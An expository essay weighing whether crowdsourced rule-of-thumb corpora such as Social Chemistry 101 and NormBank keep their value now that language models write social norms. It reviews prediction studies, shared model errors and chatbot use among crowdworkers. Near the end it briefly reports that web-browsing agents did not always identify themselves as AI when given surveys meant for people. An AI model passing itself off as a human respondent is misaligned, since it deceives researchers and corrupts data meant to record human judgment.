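# Do crowdsourced rule-of-thumb corpora still matter for frontier language models?

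## What rule-of-thumb corpora are and how they were made

A rule-of-thumb corpus is a large collection of short statements about everyday social behaviour that researchers paid people to write or label. Each statement records what somebody considers polite, rude, acceptable or wrong, for example that it is rude to run the blender at 5am or that people should report crimes. Natural language processing researchers built most of these corpora between 2019 and 2022 to teach language models about social norms, because the models of the time mostly lacked this knowledge. The writers were crowdworkers, who take on small paid tasks through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk.

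Language models can now write rules of thumb themselves, so it is no longer obvious what the corpora are good for. That depends a good deal on their entries, which vary more between corpora than you might expect from their shared label.

The term comes from *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), which defines a rule of thumb as a descriptive cultural norm that takes the form of a judgment on an action. "Descriptive" means that the rule records what people think, whether or not they are right. Every rule in the corpus should split into a judgment and an action. In "It is rude to interrupt people", for example, the judgment is "it is rude" and the action is "to interrupt people".

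One situation usually calls up several rules. Forbes and colleagues illustrate this with "Punching a friend who stole from me", for which they give four:

1. It is unacceptable to injure a person.
2. People should not steal from others.
3. It is bad to betray a friend.
4. It is OK to want to take revenge.

The rule against injury and the rule excusing the desire for revenge are about the narrator, who threw the punch. The rules against theft and betrayal are about the friend. The situation doesn't mention betrayal, so whoever writes that rule has to notice that stealing from a friend is a different offence from stealing from a stranger. The rule about revenge excuses only wanting it, so it doesn't contradict the rule against injury.

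None of the four rules settles whether the punch was justified. Deciding that would require weighing them against each other, and the list doesn't include weights. The format therefore leaves the judgment open, although people who complain that these corpora reduce morality to slogans have a point about some later uses.

### Social Chemistry 101

Forbes and colleagues collected 104,000 one-line situations, then had crowdworkers write norms for them. The situations came from four sources: the titles of posts on two Reddit forums (one where people confess things, one where they ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel), the advice column Dear Abby, and a corpus of very short everyday stories. People write to an advice column or a forum when something has gone wrong between them and someone else, so the corpus contains many quarrels, grudges and guilty secrets. The everyday stories make it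 somewhat closer to ordinary life.

Workers read a situation and wrote rules of thumb based on it. Each rule had to contain a judgment and an action and make sense to a reader who had never seen the situation. It could not be too vague ("It is bad to do bad things") or so specific that it applied only to that situation. When a worker wrote several rules for the same situation, each had to express a different idea. For example, "It is bad to be dishonest" did not count as a second rule after "It is good to be honest."

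The result was 292,000 rules, or a little under three for each situation. Later work often treats these rules as a sample of human norms, though only 137 workers wrote them, an average of more than 2,000 each.

Workers also labeled the rules on 12 attributes, and these labels and the free-text parts total more than 4.5 million annotations. Some attributes describe the rule as a whole: whether it concerns ethics, social convention or merely good advice, which "moral foundations" it touches (categories from moral psychology that include care, fairness, loyalty and authority), and what share of people would probably agree with it. Others describe the action inside the rule: how good or bad it is, how much cultural pressure people feel about it, and whether it is legal. Running a blender at 5am and stealing from a friend are both bad, but only the theft is a crime, a difference that a single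 good-or-bad label would miss. The agreement figure is a worker's guess about what other people think, not a poll result.

### NormBank

A rule written as a free-standing sentence leaves out the circumstances. Yelling is rude except on a roller coaster, and asking strangers about their sex lives is rude unless a doctor does it at a routine check-up. *NormBank* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses cases like these to criticise Delphi, a model trained on earlier norm collections, which classified both behaviours as inappropriate because it defaulted to the most typical setting.

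Ziems and colleagues addressed this by reversing the procedure of Forbes and colleagues, who had started from a situation and asked for norms. Workers instead saw a behaviour and a setting, such as "spit" and "dentist's office", and described the circumstances in which the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected there. Spitting is unexpected for the dentist and for a patient checking in at the desk, but presumably okay for a patient in the chair.

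Drinking coffee is the example with which they introduce the corpus. The behaviour stays the same throughout, and only the setting and the person change:

| Setting | Behaviour | Conditions | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Café | Drink coffee | Role is customer | Expected |
| Café | Drink coffee | Role is barista, and the barista is working | Unexpected |
| Classroom | Drink coffee | Role is student, and the student is a child | Unexpected |

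A rule of thumb in the style of Social Chemistry 101 could cover any one of these rows ("Baristas shouldn't drink coffee on the job"). But the sentence format doesn't link the rows systematically, so a reader or a program can't identify exactly which change of circumstance flipped the label.

NormBank's entries are labelled sets of structured conditions rather than sentences. Each condition has four fields: a category (environment, role, attribute or behaviour), a name, a relation such as "is" or "is not", and a value. Workers picked most of these from drop-down menus and joined the conditions with AND and OR. One entry labels smoking a cigar in a limousine as okay when four conditions hold: the smoker is an adult, the other passenger is older than a schoolchild, that passenger does not mind smoke, and the limousine's rules do not forbid it. English sentences attributed to NormBank were assembled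 from these fields by a researcher or a program.

Two conditions of this kind can each leave a behavior acceptable but together make it unacceptable. It is typically fine to drink soda while working, and for a waiter to drink soda, but not for a waiter to drink soda while working. Logicians call reasoning non-monotonic when a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, and Ziems and colleagues built the corpus around cases where this happens.

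Making the corpus took a mixture of machine and human work:

- The researchers drew up 129 settings, from amusement parks to elevators, out of two existing databases.
- They prompted GPT-3, the large OpenAI model of the period, to list roles for each setting ("Some roles at a casino:"), and got 928 different roles in all.
- They had GPT-3 propose behaviours too, including ones that would be out of place, and filtered these down to about 113 per setting.
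- Crowdworkers then supplied the conditions for each label, and could add their own wherever the menus fell short.

The corpus has 155,000 norms with an average of 2.6 conditions each. About 94% of the conditions fit the researchers' scheme of categories, and in 69% of cases workers found the exact value they wanted on the menu. The workers were English speakers living in the United States in 2022, and their median pay was $30 an hour. They had to pass a six-question test and then a trial round, in which the researchers wrote 75 to 200 words of individual feedback on each of 2,502 submissions. Even so, outside raters who checked a sample judged only around half the entries fully correct.

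The labels mean something different from the judgments in Social Chemistry 101. "Expected" covers both behaviour that duty requires and behaviour that is simply very likely, while "unexpected" ranges from the forbidden to the merely improbable. Ziems and colleagues chose these neutral terms to describe regularities in social life without ruling on right and wrong. As a result, a label alone does not distinguish a taboo from an oddity. Growing tomatoes in a freezing garden without a greenhouse and talking about sex as a barista in a café are both labelled unexpected, though only the second would offend anybody.

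### The datasets that grew out of Social Chemistry 101

Other researchers soon built on the 2020 corpus, some reusing its rules and others only its format. By 2022, a fair part of the work on norms in language models derived from it.

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) was the earliest. It gave crowdworkers three norms from Social Chemistry 101 and asked them to choose one and write a branching seven-sentence story. The sentences are the norm, a situation, an intention, a moral action with its consequence, and an immoral action with its consequence. In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie. On the moral branch, he walks her on the leash for an hour and she flops on the floor at home. On the immoral branch, he lets her off the leash, she jumps on a pedestrian, and there is talk of animal control. By design, both actions achieve what James wanted and differ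 only in whether they follow the norm. Workers wrote about 14,000 stories, of which 12,000 passed the checks.

The Commonsense Norm Bank is a compilation of existing datasets and is unrelated to NormBank. According to Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, about 1.5 million of its 1.7 million judgments come from Social Chemistry 101, 144,000 from Moral Stories, and the rest from two other datasets, on social bias and on clear-cut ethical cases. The total exceeds the 292,000 rules of thumb in Social Chemistry 101 because the researchers used templates to turn the source material into questions, statements and descriptions, each with an answer. They describe the judgments as coming primarily from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, so the size of the compilation does not imply a correspondingly wide range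 of people or opinions.

*The Moral Integrity Corpus* (Ziems, Yu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same format to chatbot answers instead of situations. The researchers put questions from another Reddit forum to three chatbots of the day and had workers write rules of thumb about the answers. The corpus contains 99,000 rules on 38,000 exchanges. Three workers handled each exchange independently, and their rules often conflict. When a chatbot claimed to smoke marijuana illegally to relax, the researchers kept both a rule that breaking the law is wrong and one that trying recreational drugs is okay.

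*ProsocialDialog* (Kim, Yu and colleagues, 2022) contains 58,000 conversations in which one speaker brings up something objectionable and the other tries to change their mind. GPT-3 wrote the first speaker's lines, partly to spare people from writing them, and crowdworkers wrote the replies. Each reply to a problematic remark is based on one or two rules of thumb, and the dataset contains 160,000 different rules. Workers could write their own or pick from a list of candidates. For situations taken from Social Chemistry 101, the candidates were the original human-written rules. For another group of situations, a model trained on Social Chemistry 101 wrote the candidates.

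Some of these corpora combine human and machine work. People approved every rule in ProsocialDialog but did not write all of them. For NormBank, GPT-3 proposed the behaviours and people chose the conditions. Social Chemistry 101 is the most human of the group, at least in the wording of its rules.

Researchers have also used the format in other languages. *CMoralEval* (Yu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) draws rules of thumb from stories on a Chinese television programme about morality to test Chinese language models. But breaking a rule of thumb is not always immoral. For example, a delivery rider who stops to save a drowning person might break the rule of bringing the food on time. Yu and colleagues therefore added five broader principles, including goodness and filial piety, and counted an option as immoral only if it violated one of those.

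### Why researchers needed people to write the rules

In 2020 the alternative to paying crowdworkers was to ask a language model, and the natural candidate was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released the year before. Forbes and colleagues report that GPT-2 produced nothing resembling a rule of thumb without fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. After fine-tuning on the corpus, models of the same generation could write relevant rules for situations they had not seen, sometimes rules that were not in the corpus. They could also be steered toward a requested attribute, such as a rule about something bad rather than something good. This was the paper's main experimental result, and on its face it was a strong argument for the corpus, because the ability appeared only after training on it.

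There are two possible explanations for GPT-2's failure without fine-tuning, though. It may have learned nothing about the norms. Or it may have learned a good deal about them from its training text but failed to state them as one-sentence judgments, because it had been trained only to predict text and not to follow instructions.

On a slide from a 2021 lecture on the project, Forbes and colleagues had two models continue the opening "Today my roommate used the blender at 5am! I was…" The largest version of GPT-2 had the narrator in disbelief at something "so amazing". GPT-3 had the narrator very upset, banging on the door and yelling for quiet. This is weak evidence, since it is a single example that the lecturers presumably picked because it was funny. Still, the GPT-2 continuation seems to show real ignorance and not just a problem of format. GPT-3, which came out in the same year as the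 corpus, apparently learned that a blender at 5am is annoying without any teaching from crowdworkers.

However, a model could identify a norm and still not follow it. In 2022 Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3 and two other leading systems the remark "I saw someone overdose and didn't tell anyone," and all three condoned it. The researchers blamed training data in which people mostly agree with each other. The usual safety measure then was to change the subject with a canned reply, which interrupted the conversation and could also shut down harmless talk about race or gender. With a rule of thumb, a chatbot could instead tell the speaker what was wrong and why. Ziems and colleagues gave a similar reason for the Moral Integrity Corpus, arguing that any method of making chatbots behave well needed people to supply the judgments it learned from.

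So the case for the corpora was that there were too few models that could state norms and too few human judgments to steer models with. A model that writes fluent rules solves the first problem. Whether it solves the second is less clear and depends on what the judgments are for.

### Three uses

The most prominent use was as training data. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained Delphi on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they called a moral textbook for machines. Kim and colleagues trained one model to detect problems in a conversation and write the relevant rule of thumb, and a separate model to hold the conversation, so that they could update only the rule-writer if norms changed. In both cases, the corpus is useful only if training on it adds to what the model knows or changes what it does.

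A second use is as an **evaluation reference**, where researchers show a model a situation and compare its judgment with the crowdworkers'. The model need not learn from the human answers, but they must be sound and it must not have seen them in training. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that test the moral competence of language models. It found that 52 of them score the model against a reference standard, and that crowdworkers' annotations are a common choice. The paper also objects to this practice, on the ground that many moral questions have more than one reasonable answer.

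The remaining use, as an **inspectable record**, gets the least attention. Anyone who doubts a rule can look it up, count similar rules, and ask what sort of people wrote it. How much they can learn about the writers varies by corpus. For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues asked the workers about their politics and report that a quarter of them leaned conservative. They released similar surveys with NormBank. Jiang and colleagues publish a datasheet for the Commonsense Norm Bank, but getting the data itself requires filling in a form. This use doesn't depend on how well a model can write rules, because the corpus is of interest as a record of judgments that particular people made at a particular time.

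## The case that current models have made the corpora unnecessary

Researchers paid for rule-of-thumb corpora because GPT-2 could not write rules of thumb, and current models can. The argument that the corpora are now redundant starts there and has three steps:

1. The text that a model learns from in pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, already contains everyday norms. People complain about their roommates on Reddit and in letters to advice columns, which is where Forbes and colleagues found many of their situations in the first place.
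2. A current model can state these norms when someone asks for them, without further training.
3. Generating new norms costs little. Anyone who needs rules for a hospital ward or a group chat can have a model write them, instead of searching a list from 2020 that may cover neither.

If all of this is true, a corpus is an old and partial copy of something the model already has.

It is hard to find a researcher who says outright that current models have made the corpora unnecessary, though some come close. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* reports that several authors regard models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing", because so many people contributed to the training text. The legal scholar Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, proposes using models to estimate how ordinary people judge what is reasonable. Schröder, Morgenroth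 and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, criticise the use of models as stand-ins for participants in psychology experiments, but note that none of the researchers they cite wants to replace participants altogether. None of these authors is discussing norm corpora. The argument that the corpora are now redundant is an inference from what models can do and how researchers now build norm datasets, and it would be unfair to attribute it to any of them.

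### Predicting 555 everyday judgments

The best evidence that pretraining supplies the norms comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). Its survey follows a method from a 1974 psychology study, pairing 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations. This gives 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus, flirting at a job interview or doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator. Mechanical pairing helps the test because it produces scenarios like the last one, which few people can have written about, so a model presumably has to work out an answer and not just remember one.

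The survey had 555 participants, all from the United States, with a balance of genders, ages, political views and education levels. Each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

Strimling and colleagues asked each model to imagine that a number of people from the United States had rated a scenario on this scale, and to estimate their average rating to two decimals without comment. They specified in the prompt that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface. They gave each model every scenario five times and averaged the answers.

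They scored each person and model by mean absolute error, which is the distance between a rating and the average human rating for the same scenario, averaged over all scenarios. Ratings that were too high or too low by the same amount counted equally.

| Model | Participants it beat, rounded estimates | Participants it beat, decimal estimates | Error, rounded estimates | Error, decimal estimates |
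|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 99.6% | 100% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.0% | 98.0% | 0.95 | 0.87 |

Rounding the model estimates makes the comparison fairer, because participants could only answer in whole numbers. With rounding, GPT-4.5 no longer beats every participant, but only two of the 555 did better. The newer GPT-5 put the scenarios in a slightly more accurate order than GPT-4.5 did, but its estimates were further from the human averages.

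Reading in church is an example of how the measure works and how badly a good model can miss. The participants' average answer was 6.43 and GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, an error of 3.70. A participant who answered 6 was off by 0.43, and even one who answered 9 was off by only 2.57. Claude Sonnet 4 estimated 2.35, and Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated 4.92.

Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models interpreted the phrase as reading a private book during the service, while the participants thought of hymns and scripture. That can't be the full explanation, since GPT-5's estimate of about 8 erred in the other direction. The phrase is ambiguous, and the human average may well combine people who pictured a Bible with others who pictured a paperback. A rule of thumb such as "It's rude to read a novel during the sermon" would have removed the ambiguity.

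Some of the other large errors look like flukes. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72, but the three later models all came within 1.2 points of the human rating. Other errors recur in all four models, which rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did and mumbling there as less acceptable. Mumbling sounds bad, but it is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. Across the whole set, the models tended to err in the same direction (pairwise correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.60), so asking a second model is a poor way to catch the first one's mistakes.

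The comparison with people has an obvious weakness because the models had to predict the average rating, while the participants gave their own. If a participant thinks it is fine to bring a dog on a bus but knows that most people disagree, her honest rating counts as an error even though she understands the norm.

Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is more a report of what someone takes the shared norm to be than a personal preference. On this view, participants were also estimating a common standard, though nobody told them to. This is plausible for belching in an elevator but less so for cursing or praying aloud, on which many people have firm views of their own. Strimling and colleagues list the mismatch among the study's limitations. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues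 removed it by asking 320 people to estimate the average. The models still estimated it clearly better than the average person did.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, thinks the original comparison unfairly favoured people, because what people typically say defines the right answers. This would be true of people as a group, but an individual gains little advantage, since her rating is only one of dozens in the average.

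Häggström also points out that knowing a norm is different from being inclined to follow it, and the study measures only knowledge. A model might predict all 555 averages and still behave badly, so the result doesn't show whether training on norms would change what a model does.

Models' agreement with people can also depend on wording. When Schröder and colleagues slightly changed 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, the models' ratings matched human ratings significantly less well, though the size of the drop varied by model. Some of the agreement in such studies may therefore come from familiarity with the particular scenarios. This is probably less of a problem for the mechanical pairs in the 555-scenario study than for well-known moral vignettes, but Strimling and colleagues did not test this by varying the pairs' wording.

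A further gap is that no model in the study wrote a rule. Predicting a rating is easier in one respect than writing a rule of thumb, because the researcher has already chosen the behaviour, the situation and the scale, while a rule writer has to decide what is worth judging. In the example of punching a friend who stole, a model might estimate perfectly how acceptable the punch is and still never mention the betrayal. The claim that models can state norms on request therefore needs evidence from models that write them. That evidence includes studies in which raters score model-written rules about as highly as human ones, and datasets that models have written.

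### ValuePrism and Kaleido

The template for replacing crowd writing is ValuePrism, a dataset that Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) made with GPT-4 in *Value Kaleidoscope*. Their team overlapped with the one behind Delphi, and they took situations from questions the public had typed into Delphi's online demo. They kept 31,000 of the 1.3 million questions. For each situation, GPT-4 listed the relevant values, rights and duties, explained why they were relevant, and marked whether each supports the action, opposes it or could go either way. If the action is telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, for example, honesty opposes it and the friend's well-being supports it.

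The result was 218,000 entries, or about seven per situation, compared with a little under three in Social Chemistry 101. The entries are not quite rules of thumb, since "Honesty: opposes" is shorter and vaguer than "You shouldn't lie to your friends". They also repeat often, and the 97,700 values include only 4,200 different ones. The duties are closer to rules of thumb and more varied, with 12,800 different ones among 71,600.

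Sorensen and colleagues had crowdworkers check a tenth of the dataset. All three raters approved 91% of the values, rights and duties, and for 87% all three agreed with GPT-4 about whether the entry supported or opposed the action. The raters could also add anything GPT-4 had missed, but did so only 0.35% of the time. This is weaker evidence of GPT-4's completeness than it seems, because a worker paid by the task has little reason to think of a missing duty.

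In a separate study, 613 people from varied backgrounds judged 683 entries, and the researchers found no significant differences between social groups. But all the participants lived in the United States, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the groups agree.

Based on the 91% figure, Sorensen and colleagues write that the data surpasses the typical quality of human-generated data. This is about as close as anyone comes to arguing that the corpora are redundant. They also say they do not assume GPT-4's output is correct or representative, and warn that it may favour the values of majority groups.

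The 91% is not directly comparable with the figure for NormBank, where outside raters found only around half the entries fully correct. A NormBank entry makes a claim about a behaviour, a setting and two or three conditions, any of which can be wrong. The 91% is for simpler claims, such as that honesty is relevant to a lie, which are hard to get wrong.

The researchers then used ValuePrism to train Kaleido, a family of small open models with between 60 million and 11 billion parameters. Kaleido learned to generate values, rights and duties for a situation, judge whether each is relevant, classify whether it supports or opposes the action, and explain why. The full system generates 100 candidates, discards those it scores as irrelevant, and removes near-duplicates.

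Crowdworkers compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's on 200 situations. A score above 50% means they preferred Kaleido's. GPT-4's lists averaged 7.0 items.

| Version of Kaleido | Overall preference over GPT-4 | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 11 billion parameters | 58.3% | 8.3 |
| 3 billion, set to list more | 58.0% | 11.1 |
| 3 billion | 55.5% | 8.2 |
| 3 billion, set to list fewer | 39.0% | 5.0 |
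| 60 million | 32.0% | 8.5 |

So a student model beat its teacher with no human-written norms in its training data. Part of the margin is probably due to length, because the same 3-billion-parameter model won with eight-item lists and lost with five-item lists. But length can't explain all of it, since the smallest version wrote long lists and lost badly. The filtering also mattered, as a model of the same size, trained on the same data to write its whole list in one go, won only 42.5% of the time.

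Some of Kaleido's output would puzzle a crowdworker. It lists courtesy and harmony as reasons against honking ten times at a driver who cut in, and a "duty to express displeasure" as a reason in favour.

Kaleido did less well against people's own judgments. Sorensen and colleagues asked 18 people whether each of 700 entries was relevant to its situation, and Kaleido's relevance scores correlated only weakly with the share who said yes, at 0.25 to 0.31. They think this is probably because the model had learned something closer to what GPT-4 would write than to what people find relevant.

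They also turned Kaleido's values into a single verdict on each action and compared it with the human labels in the Commonsense Norm Bank. On the part from Social Chemistry 101, Kaleido's verdicts matched the labels 48.2% of the time, compared with 46.7% for always giving the most common label. A statistical correction fitted to the labels raised Kaleido's accuracy to 63.0%. Delphi, which was trained on such labels, scored 78.0%.

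The test was hard for a model that had never seen the labels, and a teacher model newer than GPT-4 might well narrow the gap. Still, in 2023 the machine-written data was a much better substitute for the work of listing considerations than for the crowd's verdicts.

This argument depends on low cost, and published prices for generating norms seem to be scarce, but using a model is almost certainly cheaper than paying crowdworkers. Training the 3-billion-parameter Kaleido took 19 hours on two data-centre GPUs. For NormBank, Ziems and colleagues had to pay crowdworkers by the hour and coach them individually. Checking the norms is still expensive. For ValuePrism, people wrote the situations, GPT-4 generated entries from them, and several hundred more people checked those entries.

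### Machine-written norms since 2025

Later datasets have mostly kept this division of labour, in which a model writes and people check. It had a partial precedent in NormDial, a set of dialogues about social norms. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (2024) reports that NormDial started from existing norms and added more by prompting ChatGPT.

*The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) takes its material from a children's comic strip about a rude boy and a polite one. People described the pictures, GPT-4o supplied the two principles that best fit each action, and people reviewed its choices. In *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), OpenAI's models wrote nearly everything: the moral dilemmas, the possible actions and their consequences, and a precept for each value at stake. Judges from a pool of eight, all graduate students or above,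 then assessed the reasoning.

Model-generated norms sometimes get little checking. For *Can LLMs Express Personality Across Cultures?* (2025), a model generated norms for several countries, and two students who had grown up in each country judged whether the norms were representative. For some countries, the students approved every norm. Two students can spot a plainly false norm, but they are a very small sample of a country, and nobody asked them to list norms the model had left out.

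*NormGenesis* (2025) presents machine-generated dialogues in English, Chinese and Korean that human and model judges rated above NormDial. Since ChatGPT had already written many of NormDial's norms, this result shows progress between generations of machine writing but is little evidence of how models compare with crowdworkers.

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the models of late 2026. In the paper's system, one model writes the norms that apply to a situation, and a second, much smaller model uses them to answer the user. For instance, someone who asks about sunscreen for a trip might also need to know what clothing people expect at the destination. A judge model scored the answers by checking them against the reference norms in SafeWorld, a benchmark of questions about local norms.

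Without help, the small model mentioned at least one reference norm in 52.4% of its answers. This rose to 84.3% when Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the norms and 74.9% when GPT-5.6 Terra did. With norms from a 9-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues had trained for the task, the figure was 76.8%, though a slightly larger share of the claims in the small model's answers matched the references than with Opus (53.2% against 49.4%). Opus needed no such training, so this is good evidence that current models can state norms on request. The evidence covers writing norms as well as rating them.

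The trained model also shows that current practice still relies on older collections, because the norms in its training data came from them and were not chosen by a model. Zhang and colleagues started with 610 norms from earlier datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then wrote scenarios around each norm, in which somebody was about to act, had followed the norm or had broken it, and reworded the norms to fit the scenarios.

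Other recent projects avoid machine-written norms. *CultureForest* (2026), a test of reasoning about cultural norms, takes them from the Cultural Atlas, an expert-verified reference work. *SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 3,323 norms to test whether models can tell universal norms from local ones. Its universal norms come partly from Social Chemistry 101, released six years earlier. Its local norms come from existing collections and a survey of researchers living in the countries concerned. Three people reviewed each of the 4,345 candidates, and about a quarter failed because fewer than two reviewers confirmed the proposed label.

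Relying on a model's own knowledge looks riskiest for local norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) found that four leading models estimated the differences between 90 societies at less than half their measured size.

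## The case that a written record of human judgments keeps its value

Eriksson and colleagues could measure that shortfall only because 25,422 people had answered a survey about everyday behaviour. All four models made the same mistake, so without the survey, someone comparing them with each other would have found that they agreed and might well have concluded that they were right.

The main argument for keeping human judgments on file, even though models can write fluent norms, is that another model's opinion is a poor test of a claim about what people think. The older corpora are also almost certainly human text, because crowdworkers wrote them before chatbots were common. And a critic can look up an entry in a corpus and dispute it, which is hard to do with something a model has absorbed in training. Each of these arguments has some merit, but they support some corpora much better than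 others.

### Shared errors and scattered errors

In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, the six models that beat the average person at estimating ratings of the 555 scenarios made similar errors to one another, and each model made similar errors from run to run. Averaging the estimates of several models therefore improved accuracy very little.

The 320 people in the study often gave extreme right-or-wrong judgments, although the task was to estimate an average. But each person was wrong in a different way, so averaging their estimates cancelled a lot of the error and made the result much more accurate. Groups that combined people and models did substantially better than people or models alone.

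A group of people and models can be more accurate than a group of models alone, even when each person is less accurate than each model. Suppose all estimators have the same typical (root-mean-square) error, none leans high or low overall, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. Averaging n estimators shrinks the typical error to √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) of its original size. With ρ = 0, 25 estimators cut it to a fifth. If the errors of models had ρ = 0.5, no number of models could cut it below 71%. Averaging just one model with a human crowd would also cut it to 71%, if the crowd's average is as accurate as the model and its errors are unrelated to the model's. Real crowds have blind spots too, so the gain in practice will differ.

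Adding a few hundred error-prone people helped, which fits poorly with the view of models as a "distilled form of crowdsourcing". *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* discusses that view along with the assumption that training yields something like the average human contributor. If a model already contained the crowd's average, the extra people should mostly have added noise.

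*Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a different task, in which models responded to headlines chosen to bring out bias. Weighted averages of several models reduced the bias but could not remove it. In groups that included people, the remaining bias was no longer statistically significant.

These experiments don't yet make a case for Social Chemistry 101, because the people in them gave fresh answers. Averaging also requires several people to answer the same question, and *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the corpus's 292,000 rules have labels from only one worker each. The exception is a set of 400 rules, 100 from each of the corpus's four sources, that were each labelled by 50 workers. That set is closer to a survey, though the workers often disagreed.

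A single label has all the error of one person's judgment, and a good model is usually better than one person at estimating what people in general think. So when a current model's answer conflicts with a label from 2020, the label isn't automatically right. But the conflict is worth investigating because the label is independent of the model, and resolving it may require asking more people.

Researchers who study words have reached a similar position. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, advise on using models to estimate properties such as how familiar a word is, which psychologists normally measure by asking volunteers. In their own test, model estimates had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings, and 0.9 after fine-tuning. They still tell researchers to validate model estimates against human ratings. Human ratings are by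 definition at least the right kind of evidence about how people rate a word, but model estimates have to be shown to match them.

But validation requires human ratings for only some of the words, or the model would save no work. By the same logic, the independence argument seems to require only a moderate number of norms with many human answers each. The 400 rules fit that description better than the other 291,600.

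### Text from before chatbots

Workers made Social Chemistry 101 between November 2019 and May 2020, according to Galarnyk and colleagues. ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A worker who wanted a machine to write rules of thumb in early 2020 would have had to use something like GPT-2, which could write them only after fine-tuning on such rules.

Researchers can no longer take this for granted. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a short survey on drones and privacy with 250 participants in the United States. They recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, a rival platform aimed at academic researchers, and recorded what participants typed, copied and pasted.

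They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere (ignoring snippets under ten words), who pasted at least once per open question, or who admitted to using a model. One participant pasted an answer that still contained "Ask ChatGPT", a label from ChatGPT's interface, and deleted those words before submitting.

| Platform | Version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using a model |
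|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes, copying and pasting disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The last figure is a rougher estimate because the main test relied on pasting. Even with pasting blocked, 29.4% of participants gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies.

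Forbes and colleagues recruited their workers on Mechanical Turk, as did Ziems and colleagues. For NormBank, workers had to be in the United States and have an approval rate of at least 98% over at least 100 tasks. Xu and Malkin set nearly the same conditions three years later. Ziems and colleagues also tested and coached their workers, which would probably deter many people who paste from a chatbot. But a researcher who repeated only the basic recruitment today, without further checks, could end up with a corpus written largely by models.

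The 83.7% figure is uncertain. It comes from 49 participants, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm who had used a model or whether the model had written an answer or only tidied it up. About 41% of these participants had closely related internet addresses, so a few operators may account for many of the responses. The earlier estimates they cite are lower. One is that 33% to 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a model on a summarising task, and another is that roughly 30% of open-ended answers in crowdsourced surveys after ChatGPT's release were machine-written.

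Machine-written answers are a concern for a collection of norms because they may differ from human ones in substance. When participants were asked how drone operators should handle personal data, the answers suspected of being machine-written were longer (a median of 31 words against 12) and covered more themes (four against one), but they also resembled each other more. Only 11.1% included a call for the data to be deleted, compared with 29.6% of the rest. Xu and Malkin also asked all participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Of the 46 flagged participants, 16 chose a scientist, and six of these picked Alan Turing. Only one of the other participants chose a scientist.

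The platforms may explain part of the contrast. The table implies that 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk, but only eight of the 153 others did. Xu and Malkin warn that some flagged participants may simply have answered the multiple-choice questions at random. Even so, answers from models are likely to contain the models' common errors. A researcher who used such answers to check a model would partly be checking the model against itself, and would lose the independence that made human data worth collecting.

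The Prolific results suggest that this does not make the old corpora irreplaceable. Asking participants not to use AI brought the share flagged from 8% to zero, although with 50 people that is a difference of four participants. Researchers could still get human-written norms in 2025 if they chose the right platform and asked participants not to use AI.

Collecting judgments that are known to come from people may be getting harder. Xu and Malkin collected their data before agents that operate a web browser were generally available. When they tested agents from three companies, the agents often but not always identified themselves as AI and declined to answer surveys meant for people. Researchers are evidently worried, since the questionnaire for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of people who run crowdsourcing studies, includes a question on whether respondents used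 generative AI to fill it in.

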